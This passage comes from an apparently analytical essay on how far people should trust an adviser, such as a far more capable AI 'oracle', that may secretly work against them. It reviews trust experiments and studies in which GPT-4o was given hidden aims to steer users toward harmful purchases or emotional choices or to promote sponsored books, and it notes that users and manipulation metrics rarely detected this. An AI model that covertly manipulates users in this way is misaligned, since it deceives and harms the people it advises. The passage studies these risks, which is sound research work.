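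Part of the problem is that 153 choices between two options contain too little information to estimate all seven of the model's settings well. When Karvelis and colleagues simulated players with known settings and fitted the model to their choices, they recovered three of the seven poorly. People also trusted the adviser more in the second session, without becoming more accurate. The researchers suggest some participants may have suspected a trick in the first session and relaxed once they knew the procedure.

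The task works better for groups. On average, people rated the adviser as more helpful when the advice was better, and the model's estimates of fidelity agreed with those ratings. But the low reliability casts doubt on the original finding that two of the model's settings explained half the variation in players' scores on a questionnaire about empathy and perspective-taking. That result came from only 16 players, and one of the two settings was the one that scored 0.04. The later study used a somewhat different version of the task, so it doesn't settle whether the original finding holds.

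### When the sender may be a friend or an enemy

The experiment most like the oracle problem is based on Sobel's model of credibility. Ettinger and Jehiel matched each receiver with a sender for 20 rounds, one of which counted more than the others. Some senders were machines that always told the truth, and the rest were people who gained when the receiver made bad decisions. After each round, the receiver learned whether the sender had lied.

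Most receivers who had not yet caught their sender in a lie showed no extra caution in the important round. Ettinger and Jehiel found that these receivers were more trusting than they would be in equilibrium, and that hostile senders earned more by telling the truth until that round and then lying than by any other observed strategy. The results fit a model in which three-quarters of people reason coarsely. Roughly, these people know how often hostile senders lie on average but ignore the timing of the lies, so they greatly overestimate how strongly a clean record suggests that a sender isn't hostile.

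The mistake may be smaller than it looks, because only about a quarter of hostile senders used this strategy. Suppose that half of all senders are honest, and that every other hostile sender has lied at least once before the important round. A sender with a clean record is then honest with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. A receiver choosing between two options with equal stakes would be right to follow the advice without treating it as certain. If every hostile sender used the strategy, the probability would be 50%.

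Even a sender whose interests match the receiver's may lie. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) ran games in which interests were sometimes aligned and sometimes opposed, and found more miscommunication than earlier experiments had. Some senders lied to stop the receiver from earning more than they did. Such lies can matter a great deal when trust is close to the threshold. Suppose there are two options, interests are aligned 60% of the time, and opposed senders always lie. If aligned senders always tell the truth, the advice is right 60% of the time. If they lie one time in five, it is right only 48% of the time, and the receiver would do better to toss a coin.

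Telling people about an adviser's interests doesn't reliably correct how much they trust the adviser. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found deceptive advice and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced trust in honest advisers, even when people had enough information to see that the advice was good. Trust fell less when people were told explicitly that the conflict came from circumstances outside the adviser's control. People also trusted advisers more when the advice went against the adviser's own interests, as they should if the adviser loses something by giving it.

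People therefore trust advisers too much in some cases and too little in others. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which some receivers also trusted messages too much, despite knowing the sender's incentives, while others discounted them too heavily. This may be because people respond more to visible signs, such as a clean record or a disclosed conflict, than to what the adviser would gain by lying at that moment.

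### Assuming that an AI shares one's preferences

People may also start with the wrong idea of what an AI adviser would do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people to make choices about risk, delayed payments, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what the AI model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The table shows the averages for three of the problems.

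| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems that people both faced and made predictions about, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's. In eight of them, people expected the AI to differ from them in the right direction, but on average they predicted only 8% to 20% of the actual difference. In the ninth, the bet with a 35% chance, they expected the AI to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet much less. People also expected the AI to share their personal tastes. Someone who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. This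 tendency was no weaker among people with more experience of AI. In a follow-up with another 300 people, the tendency was about as strong when they predicted other humans' choices, although their average predictions of humans were much more accurate.

He and colleagues show that these errors make people delegate too many decisions, and that a better-aligned AI can then leave them worse off. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and the ideal one, and a default choice gives an average loss of 1. The AI always misses the ideal by 2.1, so delegating gives a loss of 4.41, but the user notices only half of the gap and expects a loss of about 1.10. The user sensibly sticks to the default. If an improved AI misses by 1.9, the user expects a loss of about 0.90 and delegates whenever the effort of studying the problem would be a larger loss than that. The real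 loss from delegating is 3.61, more than three times the average loss from the default.

This experiment suggests that people's initial estimate of p may be too high, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too low, although the AI wasn't hostile and nobody had to judge its motives. The researchers expect that newer models may behave more as people predict. They think the tendency to project personal tastes will last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI.

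### AI advisers that secretly work against the user

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing an anti-aligned oracle in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o and to hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The first version tried to help. The second secretly tried to steer the person to a particular harmful option, with partial credit for either of the other two harmful options. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

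People rated the options, talked with the AI for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Decision and change | Helpful AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
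| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different rates of harmful switches for purchases, 35.8% with the helpful AI and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim. The gap between the two groups is large either way.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how probable it must be that an AI is helpful before it is worth consulting. If each switch to the best option counts as a gain of 1 and each switch to a harmful option as a loss of 1, then for emotional problems the helpful AI adds 0.154 per decision and the AI with a hidden aim subtracts 0.306. By the threshold rule, an unsuspecting user should consult the AI only if it is more than about 67% likely to be helpful. For purchases, the threshold is about 94%, but if the abstract's figures are used instead, even the helpful AI does more harm than good. The estimate is crude because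 it treats all harmful options as equally bad and the study had no group that decided without an AI.

Giving the AI a list of tactics as well as a hidden aim made little difference to what people chose. Most people didn't recognise the AI as harmful. In the purchasing scenarios, 87% of people who used the AI with a hidden aim found it helpful, compared with 98% for the genuinely helpful one. Without being asked, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, and this rose to 29% when the AI also had the tactics. The tactics may have made the motive easier to notice without making the AI more effective. In the scenarios about emotional problems, fewer than 10% of people in any group mentioned such signs.

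People also have trouble noticing when an AI is promoting products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with an AI's help and could then keep it or take a dollar instead. Each person's score was the share of the products they identified as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The average was 17.9% when the AI actively promoted the sponsored books and 9.5% when it was also instructed to hide what it was doing. The AI's goal was to sell books, not to harm the buyer.

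A larger study measured beliefs instead of choices. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and UK talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. The AI had a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial one or none, depending on the group. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their answers changed by about 16 points on average. This average counts changes in either direction, and the median change was close to zero, so it doesn't show that the AI could move people toward its hidden aim.

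Shen and colleagues applied nine existing measures of manipulation and persuasion to the conversations. Only one correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and that correlation was weak, at 0.14. AI models that tried to predict the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. An advisee that used a second AI to look for manipulative language might therefore get a warning when its beliefs had hardly changed, and no warning when they had changed a lot.

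### Applying the results to a far more capable oracle

None of these advisers was far more capable than the people it advised. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study could read descriptions of all four options and, in principle, work out which was best. The AI had an advantage in persuasion but no important facts that they lacked. A far more capable oracle could, if anti-aligned, recommend an option that the advisee could not recognise as harmful, and an aligned one could offer benefits that were unavailable in these experiments. Both G and L could therefore be much larger, and their ratio, which determines the threshold for p, could be quite different.

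The AI experiments also don't show how well a suspicious advisee would do. Participants had little reason to think that their assistant might be working against them, so they acted almost as if p were 1. An advisee that knew p was 0.5 might ignore the AI, check its claims or ask more searching questions. Diaconescu and colleagues did warn their players about changing incentives, and the players gave little weight to the least reliable advisers. But the players saw the result of each bet immediately, while the effects of an oracle's advice might take years to appear.

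The conversations were short, so they don't show what would happen over a longer relationship. An oracle could learn which arguments work on a particular advisee, and the advisee could get better at spotting them. A more capable model might also benefit from psychological tactics, even though GPT-4o used them poorly. Sabour and colleagues note that the ability to manipulate may vary between models, and that newer systems may find strategies not on their list.
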